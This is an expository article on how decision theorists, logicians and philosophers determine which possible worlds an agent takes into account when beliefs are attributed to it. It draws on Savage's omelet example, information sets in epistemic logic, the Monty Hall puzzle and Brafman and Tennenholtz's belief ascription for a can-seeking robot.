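# How to Determine Which Possible Worlds an Agent Takes into Account

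## What a set of possible worlds is and why belief attribution needs one

Decision theorists and logicians use the term "possible world" to mean one complete way things could be. They describe what an agent believes as the set of possible worlds it takes into account when it acts. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a machine. To say what any of these agents believes, an outsider has to determine which worlds belong in the set. This problem arises in decision theory, epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge and belief), the philosophy of mind and the study of artificial agents.

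Brafman and Tennenholtz's *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* describes a robot that has to find a small can. The can is at A, B or C, and the robot can recognise it from two metres away. Suppose an onlooker watches the robot set off and says, "It believes the can is at A." The meaning of this remark depends on which places the onlooker has in mind. If they are A, B and C, the remark means that the robot has ruled out B and C. If they also include a cupboard D, it means that the robot has ruled out D as well, even though D may play no part in anything the robot does.

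### States, acts and beliefs

Most of the vocabulary for such lists comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) defines a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Exactly one state is true. The state space contains all the states that a model allows before any information comes in, and an event is a set of states. If each of a dozen eggs is either good or rotten, the state space has $2^{12}$, or 4,096, states. The event that exactly one egg is rotten contains 12 of them, and the event that at least one is rotten contains all but one. A proposition such as "some egg is rotten" corresponds to an event, the set of states in which it is true.

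An outcome (Savage calls it a "consequence") is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. In Savage's example, a cook finds five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, beside it. The cook has three options, and the outcome of each depends on whether the sixth egg is good. The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how much the cook values each outcome. They are invented for this example, as Savage's table has no numbers.

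| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet (10) | No omelet, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost (6) | Five-egg omelet (8) |

To choose an act from the table, the cook needs a belief set (the states the cook takes into account) and a decision rule. A cautious rule picks the act with the best worst case; another picks the act with the best average. A cook who takes only the good egg into account breaks it into the bowl. One who takes only the rotten egg into account throws it away. One who takes both into account uses the saucer under either rule, because the saucer's worst case is 7, against 0 for the bowl and 6 for throwing the egg away, and its average is 8, against 5 and 7. The options, the utilities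 and the egg are the same in all three cases, but the three belief sets lead to three different acts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the general point that the chosen action can still vary markedly with the state space when the options, the welfare function and the decision rule are fixed.

Belief itself now has a short definition. An agent believes a proposition if the proposition holds in every state of its belief set. Logicians write this, as in *A Semantics for Belief in Simplicial Complexes* (2025), as

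$$w \models B_a \varphi \ \text{ iff } \ w' \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } w' \in Q_a(w),$$

where $Q_a(w)$ is the belief set that agent $a$ has when $w$ is the true world. If the robot's belief set contains only the state with the can at A, the robot believes that the can is at A. If it contains A and B, the robot believes that the can is not at C and has no belief about which of the other two it is. So a smaller set means more beliefs. An empty set would make the robot believe everything, contradictions included, and Brafman and Tennenholtz require the set to have at least one member.

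Savage's full theory also gives each state a probability. It still needs a list of states, because the probabilities have to add up to one over the states already on the list.

### Who draws up the list

The cook's problem can be described with more than two states. If the cook cares about the one brown egg in a dozen, Savage lets the world be either that egg or the whole dozen. The state "the brown egg is rotten" in the smaller world corresponds to $2^{11}$, or 2,048, states of the larger one, which differ in which of the other eleven eggs are rotten. The states of the smaller world therefore partition the larger one into cells that do not overlap and together cover it. For Savage, a small world comes from a larger one by neglecting distinctions between states. He separates this from dropping states outright, which he allows may be useful when the person regards them as "virtually impossible".

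Using the largest world, the entire history of the universe, would avoid the need to choose one, but Savage found that idea too vague to work with. It would also demand too much of anyone. Taken to its limit, the maxim "look before you leap" would have a person survey every state and settle a policy for the rest of their life at once, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". Nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way, so people use a world small enough for the maxim to be workable. Savage was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds" and attributed the selection to judgment and experience.

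Later readers disagree about what Savage conceded. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Binmore takes Savage to have restricted his theory to small worlds, where an agent can always think through what might happen before acting; in a large world, some possibilities can't be considered until they arise. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) takes the theory to be meant for the "grand world", where outcomes specify everything the agent cares about, with small worlds as acceptable stand-ins if they resemble it closely enough. Savage's text partly supports both readings. He uses the grand world, "tongue in cheek", to define a satisfactory small world, but bases any claim to realism on the isolated decisions people actually face. On either reading, the table an observer writes down for an agent is a simplification that someone chose.

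The simplification can lead an observer to attribute the wrong beliefs to an agent. Savage imagines a man, Jones, who would value a convertible more if he gets a long holiday in the sun. For illustration, say the holiday has a probability of one half, and the car is worth 3 to Jones with the holiday and 1 without it. A bet that wins him the car if the holiday happens is then worth 1.5 to him, and a bet that wins him the car if it doesn't is worth 0.5. An observer whose small world has "wins a convertible" as a single fixed outcome will conclude from those values that Jones thinks the holiday 75 per cent likely. Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all his axioms of rational preference and still yield wrong probabilities in this way. He thought the danger remote, but he had no workable test for it and called that "ground for caution".

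Decision theory still "does not explain how a DM [decision maker] determines possibility," write Dominitz and Manski (2026) in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They point out that a list of states that is too short makes sound acts look bad, while one that is too long keeps poor acts under consideration. An act is dominated if some other act does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. If the cook's table leaves out the state in which the egg is rotten, the bowl dominates the saucer, but if the table includes that state, no act is dominated. Dominitz and Manski propose giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1 instead of simply including or excluding it. The degrees need not add up to one, and a leftover state for "none of the above" can have one too. The decision maker still has to supply the degrees, however, and Dominitz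 and Manski admit that advice to choose a "realistic" list only moves the vagueness to another word.

Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, builds the list of states from the acts and outcomes, defining a state as an assignment of one outcome to every act. Two acts with two possible outcomes each give $2^2$, or four, states. In his example, a sick woman either has an operation or does not, and then lives or dies. The four states are that she lives either way, that she lives only with the operation, that she lives only without it, and that she dies either way. A husband who is sure that she cannot survive without surgery rules out the first and third.

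Karni applies the recipe to the omelet by treating the bowl and the saucer as two ways of inspecting the egg, each of which may show it to be good or rotten. That again gives four states, and in two of them the inspections disagree. Savage's table leaves out those two because it is built on the assumption that inspection is infallible. Karni objects that the observer has decided this for the cook, when the cook's own understanding of eggs and saucers should count. This matters for belief attribution because an observer who draws only two columns has already attributed to the cook the belief that inspection is infallible.

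The recipe also shows how a list of states grows. If the agent discovers a third outcome, four states become nine, and five of them are new possibilities. If it discovers a third act instead, four become eight, but only because each old state splits in two. One drawback is that nobody can ever observe which state is true. A patient who has surgery at Johns Hopkins, for example, will not find out how the same surgery would have gone at the Mayo Clinic. The recipe also starts from a set of acts and a set of outcomes, so an observer must still find out which ones the agent has in mind.

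### Four ways for a state to be missing

If the observer has settled on a state space and finds that the agent acts as if one of the states were not there, there could be several quite different explanations.

An agent's information may rule out a state. The agent's local state is all the information it has at a given moment, namely its sensor readings and memory. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's model, the robot can rule out any state in which its local state would have been different. Once it has seen the can at B, it can rule out every state with the can at A. The remaining states make up the agent's information set.

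A state may also be missing from the set because the agent thinks it too implausible to count. Before the robot has seen the can, its information is consistent with all three places, but it may act as if only A and B were possible, and its route can reveal this. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore make the belief set a subset of the information set, sometimes a much smaller one. Savage's "virtually impossible" states are missing for this reason.

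A state can also be absent because the agent leaves it out of a particular decision. Bradley observes that someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should consider rain but not a dust storm on Mars. That person doesn't think such a storm is impossible, and would readily accept the possibility if asked. Often the omission only merges states, so that "rain" covers both rain with a storm on Mars and rain without one. But thinking takes time and effort, and a hurried agent may leave out things that matter.

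Finally, the agent may never have conceived of the state at all. Schipper (2012), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception, not of information. Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, gives the example of insurers in the 1970s, most of whom had no idea that lead paint harmed people and who later faced millions of dollars in compensation. The agent may lack a whole state or only a distinction, as Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2025) illustrate with the price of oil in *Do You Know What I Mean?*. A trader who cannot imagine a price below zero, which occurred briefly early in the Covid pandemic, is missing a state, while one who can think only in steps of ten dollars is missing distinctions. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, distinguishes this case, in which the agent's list of states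 is not exhaustive, from ambiguity, in which the agent has a list but cannot settle on one set of probabilities for it.

In all four cases the agent may behave identically. What happens in a state can influence a choice only if the state enters the decision rule. If a state is left out, for whatever reason, acts that differ only in that state become equally good. Schipper describes the buyer of a firm who has to choose between two contracts that differ only in whether the buyer or the seller is responsible for a possible future lawsuit. The buyer is indifferent, which could be because she has seen a document that rules the lawsuit out, thinks it far-fetched, has decided to ignore legal risks in a quick comparison, or has never thought of a lawsuit. These buyers may behave differently when circumstances change. Merely mentioning the lawsuit would give the unaware buyer a new possibility to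 think about, while a larger sum at stake might lead the buyer who ignored legal risks to take the lawsuit into account.

### What might fix the set

Theorists have given four answers to where an agent's belief set comes from. The first is that the agent's information fixes it, so the set contains every world that its sensors and memory leave open. The second is that the agent's choices reveal it. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, accordingly treat attribution as a search for beliefs, preferences and a decision rule that fit what the agent does. The third is that the observer's interpretation supplies it. This follows the computer scientist John McCarthy's idea, which Brafman and Tennenholtz adopt, that it can be useful to ascribe beliefs to a thing whose structure contains nothing resembling them. The fourth is that the agent's internal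 states encode it. This is the natural position for the representationalist theories of belief that *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts with theories that define belief through behaviour.

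## The view that sensors and local information fix the set

In the 1980s the computer scientists Rosenschein and Kaelbling developed a way of turning statements about the world into a circuit. The programmer supplies the meaning of an input bit ("whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining"), a fixed fact (rain makes the ground wet) and a law of change (wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out). The programmer then chooses a meaning for an output bit, such as "if this bit is on, the ground is wet", and a compiler builds a circuit in which the bit has that meaning. Because the output bit is on only in states where the ground is wet, the circuit in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's terms carries the information that the ground is wet, even though it contains no sentence about rain or ground.

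On this view, an agent's possible states are those in which its local state would be exactly as it is now. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal theories of knowledge in AI and robotics*, contrasted this with the approach then current in artificial intelligence, on which a machine knows a fact only if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from its stored sentences. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, credit Rosenschein and Cynthia Dwork with independently suggesting the same idea to them, and apply it to processors in a computer network. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, made it the basis of a general theory.

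### From local states to information sets

The definition starts from a global state, which is a pair $(l, e)$. Here $l$ is the agent's local state and $e$ is the state of the environment, meaning everything else that is relevant. For the robot looking for a can, $l$ contains its position reading and whether it has seen the can, while $e$ covers where the robot and the can really are. Some pairs cannot occur. If the position reading is perfect, for example, a reading of 3 never goes with a robot at 4. The state space $S$ contains only the pairs that can occur. In the notation of Brafman and Tennenholtz, the information set is then

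$$PW(l) = \{\, w \in S : \text{the agent's local state in } w \text{ is } l \,\}.$$

The agent knows a proposition if it is true in every state in $PW(l)$. A robot with a perfect position reading therefore knows where it is, because each reading occurs in $S$ with only one position. The robot does not have to inspect its own beliefs, or even have any, because the definition depends only on which local states occur with which environments. The definition therefore applies to anything that can be in more than one state, and Fagin and colleagues find it useful to ascribe knowledge "even to wires".

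Information sets of this kind always form a partition, because each state contains exactly one local state of the agent and so belongs to exactly one set. *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the same book, illustrates this with three cards, A, B and C. Two players take one card each and leave the third face down. There are six possible deals, and a player who sees only her own card can narrow them down to two. If we write player 1's card first, her information sets are {AB, AC}, {BA, BC} and {CA, CB}, and player 2's are {BA, CA}, {AB, CB} and {AC, BC}.

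Suppose the deal is AB. Player 1 holds A and can rule out BC, but an observer must keep BC in the set because player 1 considers AC possible, and if the deal were AC, player 2 would consider BC possible. An observer describing what one agent believes about another's beliefs therefore needs some states that the first agent has ruled out.

The partition gives knowledge three properties. Whatever the agent knows is true, because the actual state is always in its own cell. If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it, and if it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. The last two properties hold because $PW(l)$ is the same set throughout a cell, and they don't require the agent to introspect. Logicians call the resulting system S5.

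The best argument for using this set is its connection with action. An agent can respond only to its local state, so an agent that follows a fixed rule does the same thing in every state in $PW(l)$. Suppose a robot is required never to close its gripper unless the can is within reach, and it closes the gripper in local state $l$. If $PW(l)$ contained a state with the can out of reach, the robot would close its gripper there too and violate the requirement. A robot that reliably meets the requirement must therefore know that the can is within reach when it closes its gripper. Moses (2016) calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions principle: if a condition is necessary for performing an action, knowing that the condition holds is also necessary.

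Fagin and colleagues illustrate the principle with a simple protocol. A sender must send a receiver one bit over a line that may lose messages. The sender keeps sending the bit until it gets an acknowledgement, because until then its local state is consistent with the receiver having received nothing. Once the receiver has the bit, it keeps sending acknowledgements forever, because if it hears nothing more, it cannot tell whether an acknowledgement got through or the line lost the sender's messages. Neither could resolve its uncertainty by reasoning better, because the missing information is not in its local state.

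### What a sensor reading leaves open

A sensor groups states by the reading it gives in each. For example, a sensor that shows "low" below 5 and "high" from 5 upwards divides the whole-number positions on a track into two cells. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern likewise represent a sensor by a partition whose cells are the observations it can return.

Most real sensors make errors, but information sets still form a partition because the sensor's reading is part of the local state and so part of the state. Suppose a robot on a long track has a position sensor that is accurate to within 1, so that at position 5 it may show 4, 5 or 6. If each state is written as (position, reading), a reading of 5 leaves the states (4, 5), (5, 5) and (6, 5), while a reading of 6 leaves (5, 6), (6, 6) and (7, 6). No state is in both sets. The sets overlap only if the observer drops the readings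 and lists positions alone, which gives {4, 5, 6} for the first reading and {5, 6, 7} for the second.

Suppose the robot stays where it is and the next reading is 7. If its local state holds both readings, its position must be in both {4, 5, 6} and {6, 7, 8}, so it must be 6. If the new reading overwrites the old one, the possible positions are {6, 7, 8}. The first result also depends on a state space in which the robot stays put between readings. If the observer includes histories in which it moves up to one step either way, the possible positions after both readings are {6, 7}.

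Halpern and Moses leave open how much of an agent's history its local state should contain. The richest choice is the complete history, which lets the agent draw every distinction it could. With anything less, the agent may forget, because two different pasts can lead to the same local state. Fagin and colleagues define an agent as having perfect recall if its current local state determines the whole sequence of local states it has been through, ignoring repetitions. They regard this as a convenient idealisation that becomes unreasonable over long periods. A sensor with ten possible readings can produce a million different sequences in six steps, and the agent would need a separate local state for each. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) point out in *What Can Machines Know?* that an agent that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory.

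A particular task may need much less than a complete record of readings. If the robot on the track stays still, the largest and smallest readings so far locate it just as well, because its possible positions run from one below the largest to one above the smallest. With readings of 5 and 7, the only possible position is 6.

This changes if the sensor can stick at 5, showing that number wherever the robot is. The state space then has one extra state for each position, in which the sensor is stuck and reads 5. The table lists the positions that are still possible for a robot that has not moved.

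| Readings in the local state | Sensor cannot stick | Sensor can stick at 5 permanently | Sensor can stick at 5 and come free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | {4, 5, 6} | every position | every position |
| 7 | {6, 7, 8} | {6, 7, 8} | {6, 7, 8} |
| 5, then 7 | {6} | {6} | {6, 7, 8} |
| 7, then 5 | {6} | {6, 7, 8} | {6, 7, 8} |

A reading of 5 now rules out no position, while a reading of 7 is as informative as before, because a stuck sensor never shows 7. If the fault is permanent, the order of the readings also matters. A 7 after a 5 proves that the 5 was genuine, because the sensor had not yet stuck, but a 5 after a 7 may be false, because the sensor may have stuck in between. The sets grow even if this particular robot's sensor never sticks, because they depend on what could happen to the sensor as well as on what does.

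### What else the signal could have been

Messages work like readings. In an example from Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, Alice sends Bob the message "Hello" over a line that may be down. If the message arrives, Bob knows the line is up, even though the message was not about the line, because he could not have received it if the line were down. If nothing arrives, he can't conclude the line is down, since Alice may not have sent anything.

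Conventions can add information too. Fagin and colleagues consider a program that learns about the world from a truthful informant, one fact at a time. Suppose the informant always begins with $p$ if $p$ is true. If the informant begins with some other fact $q$, the program can rule out every state in which $p$ is true. Without the convention, hearing $q$ first would not have settled whether $p$ is true.

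The best-known case is the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 of three, knowing that one door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and asks whether the contestant wants to switch to door 2. If the contestant lists three equally likely states, one for each place the car could be, and rules out door 3, the remaining doors each have a probability of 1/2 and there is no reason to switch.

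Grünwald and Halpern call this list the naive space. Their sophisticated space also includes what the host does. Suppose the host always opens an unpicked door that hides a goat, and tosses a coin to choose if there are two. There are then four states.

| Car is behind | Host opens | Probability | Still possible once door 3 is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | 1/6 | no |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | 1/6 | yes |
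| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 | yes |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 | no |

The two remaining states have probabilities of 1/6 and 1/3. Rescaling these to add up to one gives 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2, so the contestant should switch.

Both calculations leave doors 1 and 2 as possibilities and differ only in the probabilities. A different rule for the host could change the set itself. If he opens door 2 whenever he can, he opens door 3 only when the car is behind door 2, so the contestant who sees door 3 open can rule out door 1. If the host opens door 3 with probability $q$ when the car is behind door 1, then seeing door 3 open gives door 1 a probability of $q/(1+q)$. This equals 1/2 only if $q$ is 1. But then the host opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so no rule for the host makes the naive calculation right both when he opens door 2 and when he opens door 3.

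Grünwald and Halpern use a general test called "coarsening at random": crossing out states in the naive space gives the right probabilities if every state consistent with a signal had the same chance of producing it. This condition is certain to hold, whatever the probabilities, only if no state is consistent with more than one possible signal. The position sensor's readings overlap in this way when the observer lists positions alone. If errors of −1, 0 and +1 are equally likely everywhere, a reading of 5 has a chance of 1/3 at each of positions 4, 5 and 6, and crossing out the other positions gives the right probabilities. If the sensor tends to read high, a reading of 5 is more likely at position 4 than at position 6, and crossing out gives the wrong probabilities.

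*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example of the same error with numbers. Someone draws a number from 1 to 6 and announces either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6", choosing at random if both are true. After hearing "1 to 4", the naive calculation gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. The correct probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because a 3 or a 4 would have led to the other announcement half the time. The paper attributes the error to conditioning "within the wrong sample space", not to conditioning itself.

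These puzzles support the view that local states fix the set. Once what the contestant sees is part of the state, the definition of $PW(l)$ gives the right set and ordinary probability gives the answer. But someone has to supply the larger state space. Grünwald and Halpern discuss Judy Benjamin, who is lost in a region divided into Red and Blue territory. Headquarters tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a certain part of it. To work out what this message rules out or makes less likely, she would need a list of everything headquarters might have said and when it would have said it. As Grünwald and Halpern observe, she could hardly have known what to put on such a list until she had heard the message.

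### Where the states come from

Since $PW(l)$ is a subset of $S$, it can contain only states that the modeller has put in $S$. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge that the system designer or the person analysing the system chooses the set of possible histories. They also leave the contents of the local state to the modeller, who must decide, for example, whether Bob's local state in a model of a poker game should include his unhappy childhood. They call finding a good representation "far more of an art than a science".

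Halpern and Moses describe an extreme case in which an agent has only one local state and so cannot distinguish any world in $S$ from any other. Its information set is the whole of $S$, and it still knows every fact that is true throughout $S$, so what it knows depends on which worlds the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out worlds where sensors stick, even a stone beside the track counts as knowing that the robot's sensor cannot stick.

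Defenders can reply that the choice of $S$ is not arbitrary. Halpern and Moses hold that once we have the right assumptions about how a system works and interacts with its environment, there is a natural set of all its possible histories. For example, engineers can test whether a sensor can stick. If it can, an observer who leaves out that possibility has made a factual mistake that others can point out.

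This is a good reply for a machine built to a known specification, but even then the observer must decide which faults to include. Almost any component can fail in almost any way. If the observer includes every physically possible fault, each reading is consistent with every position, and the robot knows almost nothing about where it is. The observer therefore has to leave out faults that are too far-fetched, and the definition of $PW(l)$ doesn't determine which ones those are. For a person, there is no specification to consult. Those who think the observer's interpretation supplies the set start from this problem.

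Game theorists face a version of the same problem. They often describe each player's knowledge by a partition without saying what local states lie behind it. Aumann, who had introduced such models in 1976, asked in *Interactive epistemology I*: "What are the states? Can they be explicitly described? Where do they come from?" *Dynamic Interactive Epistemology* (Board 2002) also quotes a sharper form of the worry from Fagin and colleagues. If a state is a complete description of the world, it must include what the agents know, and so must describe the partitions that define their knowledge. But the partitions are divisions of the set of states, which is what we were trying to describe.

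The robot on the track raises no circularity, because its states consist of positions and sensor readings, and the modeller partitions them by grouping states with the same reading. The same method works for several robots, as long as the modeller can describe each one's local state in physical terms. Circularity is harder to avoid when the modeller starts with the players' knowledge itself.

Aumann's answer was to construct the states out of sentences. A state is a complete and consistent list of sentences, including sentences about what each player knows, and two states belong to the same cell of a player's partition if that player knows the same sentences in both. *How canonical is the canonical model?* (1999) proves that many other sets of partitions on the same states fit the same sentences, as many as there are subsets of the continuum (the set of real numbers). So although the construction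 seems to derive the partitions from the language alone, treating one set of them as common knowledge among the players is still an assumption, even if a meaningful one.

Board describes another way to avoid the circularity, which starts with physical facts and then adds each player's beliefs about those facts, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on without end. Aumann found this construction so convoluted that he presented it "with some diffidence". It also works less well for sets of possible states than for probabilities. If each level specifies only what a player considers possible, even the infinite hierarchy may not determine which kinds of opponent the player considers possible.

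### Logical omniscience

If a proposition is true throughout $PW(l)$, so is everything that follows from it. An agent therefore knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, as well as every logical truth. This is called logical omniscience, and no person or machine has it.

Grünwald and Halpern describe a computer that receives statements about which of 100 people have a disease, such as "at least 7 people have it" or "this person is ill or that one is healthy". There are $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$. The information set is well defined, since it contains exactly the states consistent with every statement so far, but the computer cannot list them. It could store the statements instead, but checking whether a conclusion is consistent with all of them may be very hard, and with enough statements even storing them may be infeasible.

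Fagin and colleagues accept the result but deny that it is an objection to what they mean by knowledge. On their account, someone outside the system ascribes knowledge to an agent, without assuming that the agent computes it or can answer questions with it. Suppose process 3 is faulty at some moment in a run, and an engineer says that process 2 does not know this. Fagin and colleagues take the engineer to mean that process 2 cannot distinguish that moment from one at which process 3 is working. Engineers often talk like this, and for that purpose it doesn't matter what process 2 can deduce.

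Halpern and Moses see an advantage in how much knowledge the definition attributes to an agent. If a processor cannot perform an action even with all the information in its complete history, it cannot perform it at all. A robot on the track whose only reading is 5 cannot reliably ring a bell at position 6 and nowhere else, however good its software is. But they accept that this kind of knowledge leaves out an agent's computing power, which is often crucial when knowledge is meant to correspond closely to what the agent can do. The information set therefore limits the distinctions an agent can act on. An observer who treats it as the agent's belief set will expect a chess player to know the best move in every position, because the best move follows from the rules and the position on the board.

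### Information carried and information used

An agent may also fail to use information that would take no effort to apply. Suppose the robot stores both of its readings, 5 and 7, but its program consults only the latest. Its information set is {6}, but it will act as if it might be at 6, 7 or 8. Similarly, the circuit that carries the information that the ground is wet would still carry it if its output wire were connected to nothing.

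A defender could reply that the local state should include only what the program consults. Halpern and Moses allow such choices, since they let the modeller base knowledge on the contents of a processor's memory or even on its current place in the program. If the local state leaves out the older reading, the information set becomes {6, 7, 8}, which matches the robot's behaviour. But the observer then can't work out the set from the sensors and memory alone, and must also know how the program uses its data.

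People may also disregard possibilities that their information leaves open. Fagin and colleagues imagine Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son Harry takes drugs and claims to "know" that Harry is drug-free. If Harry does take drugs, Fred is wrong, and the set of states he considers possible leaves out the actual state, which $PW(l)$ always includes.

Fred can also make the opposite mistake. His wife Harriet has told him she is visiting her friend Alice, but he has forgotten, and he thinks she may have said she was visiting her brother Bob. Harriet quarrelled with Bob the week before, so if she had mentioned him, Fred would have remembered. His failure to remember is information that rules out the state in which she said "Bob". Fred has not thought this through, so he still counts that state as possible.

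Fagin and colleagues accommodate Fred by dropping the requirement that the states an agent considers possible form a partition. They also suggest that a relation other than having the same local state can represent belief. But with these changes, Fred's sensors and memory no longer determine which states to remove from the set or add back. Brafman and Tennenholtz keep belief sets within $PW(l)$, so they can allow for Fred's mistake about Harry but not his mistake about Harriet, because the state in which she said "Bob" is outside $PW(l)$. They infer which part of $PW(l)$ an agent takes into account from what the agent chooses to do.

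## The view that choices reveal the set

Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry morning is doing something that will help her if it rains. An observer who knows that she dislikes both getting wet and carrying things can conclude that she takes rain into account. The observer needs to know in which worlds her behaviour would serve her well, but not what she saw of the sky or heard on the radio.

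The philosopher Robert Stalnaker built an account of belief on this idea in *Inquiry* (1984). Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, explains that Stalnaker wanted to show how a purely physical being can have beliefs, without assuming that its brain contains sentences. On this account, people believe a proposition if they are inclined to do what would get them what they want in a world where that proposition and their other beliefs are true. They desire something if they are inclined to do what would achieve it if their beliefs were true.

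The mention of other beliefs is necessary because no single belief explains an action such as waiting at a bus stop. The waiting makes sense only if a bus is coming, will stop there and will go the right way. Pettit (1998), in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, credits Stalnaker with a version that handles all of an agent's beliefs together. In this version, the belief set contains the worlds in which the agent's actual and potential behaviour best satisfies its desires, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of them.

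Stalnaker also used the link with action to argue that sets of worlds are the right way to describe beliefs. When people deliberate, they have to distinguish between ways the world might be, but it doesn't matter how they represent those ways. Two people may have the same beliefs about where the station is, even if one finds it with a mental map and the other with a memorised list of turnings.

On this view, two propositions true in exactly the same worlds count as one belief. Pettit points out that, since mathematical truths hold in every world, everyone already believes all of them, and a mathematician who proves a theorem discovers something everyone believed all along. This is logical omniscience again. Fagin and colleagues replied that they were not describing what an agent can work out, but that reply is harder to give here because the beliefs are supposed to explain what people do.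 "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, yet someone who would get up early to see Phosphorus may stay in bed on hearing only that Hesperus is in the morning sky. Stalnaker answers that people can also be unsure what a word refers to, so the worlds they take into account may include some in which the two names belong to different planets. He admitted that he had both an argument for his view and examples that seemed to refute it, and that the proper response was "not so clear". Stanley remains unconvinced by Stalnaker's treatment of mathematics.

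It is also unclear which behaviour should count as evidence. Pettit would leave out behaviour that results from inattention, faulty logic or weakness of will. For example, a tired driver who turns towards her old address does not believe that she still lives there. But to classify the turn as a lapse, an observer has to assume beforehand what the driver believes.

A deeper difficulty is that Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other. A person who drinks from a bottle may think it contains water and want to quench a thirst, or think it contains poison and want to die. Stalnaker therefore added a second condition, indication. A state of mind is a belief that it is raining only if, under optimal conditions, the person would be in that state only when it was raining, and because it was. Tree rings indicate a tree's age in the same way. So for Stalnaker, a state of mind is a belief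 because of its connection with action, but its content comes from its causes, and choices alone do not determine the set. Brafman and Tennenholtz avoid the circularity differently, by assuming that the observer already knows what the agent wants and how it chooses.

### Searching for beliefs that fit

In Savage's omelet example, suppose an observer knows the cook's utilities and knows that the cook picks the act with the best worst case. If the cook uses the saucer, the observer can infer that the belief set contains both states, because the cook would have chosen a different act if it contained only one.

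In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1994) wanted a general method of this kind that would show how a system's program or physical make-up is linked to its beliefs, and when we can treat something as having beliefs at all. They described beliefs, goals and a decision rule as parts of one model, which an observer can test only as a whole against what the system does.

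In Brafman and Tennenholtz's model, a protocol is a rule that gives an action for each local state. A utility function assigns a number to each possible future, from the present moment to the end of the task. A belief assignment $B$ gives each local state $l$ a belief set $B(l)$, which is a non-empty subset of the information set $PW(l)$. The belief set can contain only worlds that the agent could have reached by acting as it has so far. A protocol leads to one future from each world in $B(l)$, and its perceived outcome is the list of these futures' utilities. The decision rule compares these lists.

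The agency hypothesis connects the parts to behaviour. It states that at every local state the agent follows a protocol whose perceived outcome is at least as good, under its decision rule, as that of any other protocol open to it. For an agent that goes by the best worst case, the protocol $P$ that it follows must satisfy

$$\min_{w \in B(l)} u(P, w) \;\ge\; \min_{w \in B(l)} u(P', w) \quad \text{for every available protocol } P',$$

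where $u(P, w)$ is the utility of the future to which $P$ leads from world $w$. The observer knows or assumes everything in this inequality except $B(l)$, and looks for sets that make it true.

In the robot example, utility is 30 minus the length of the robot's path to the can. A is about 11 metres from the start, and B is about 4 metres from A. A plan to try A first and then B therefore has a utility of about 19 if the can is at A and about 15 if it is at B. If the robot's belief set is {A, B}, the plan's perceived outcome is (19, 15), whatever its utility would be if the can were at C.

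Suppose the observer sees the robot set off along the left-hand side, towards A and B but straight at neither. Three places give seven possible belief sets. A robot with only one place in its set would head directly for it. With {B, C}, it would keep further to the right, and with {A, B, C}, Brafman and Tennenholtz judge that a path up the middle would be better. They conclude that the robot's belief set is {A, B}, whether it chooses the path with the best worst case or the best average. They don't discuss {A, C}, but a robot with that set might also start out to the left, so an observer would need exact distances to exclude it.

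An action that looks pointless can still reveal beliefs. In *A preference-based interpretation of other agents' actions*, Lang (2004) describes an agent who wants a switch, x, to be on. The agent can test whether another switch, y, is on, and whether both are on, but cannot test x alone. The observer sees the agent flip y, which does not affect x. Lang's method gives two possible belief sets. The agent may believe that y is off, so that flipping it turns it on and testing for both switches then shows whether x is on. Or the agent may believe that exactly one switch is on. Testing y would then have been quicker, but Lang rules out only plans with superfluous steps, not every roundabout plan. An observer who assumed that the agent always takes the shortest plan would keep only the first set, so how much an action reveals depends on how well the observer thinks the agent plans.

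Sometimes no belief set fits an agent's choices. If a cook drops an egg on the floor and then has to clean up, throwing it away would have been better whether it was good or rotten, so no belief about the egg makes dropping it the best choice. The observer must then look for other utilities or give up the agency hypothesis. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend the hypothesis for machines by arguing that designers build them for a purpose and with assumptions about the world, so a machine acts as an agent of its designer. This is a reason to expect some fit, but a machine that takes a bad route because of a programming error will appear to have strange beliefs.

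### Predicting the next action

An observer who has found an agent's belief set can use it to predict what the agent will do. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's procedure, the observer attributes beliefs based on the agent's past actions, revises them to reflect what the agent has since observed, and then works out which action would look best to the agent. In their example, the observer expects the robot with belief set {A, B} to keep going until it is close enough to see whether the can is at A or B. If it sees the can at B, its belief set becomes {B}, and the observer expects it to turn right towards B.

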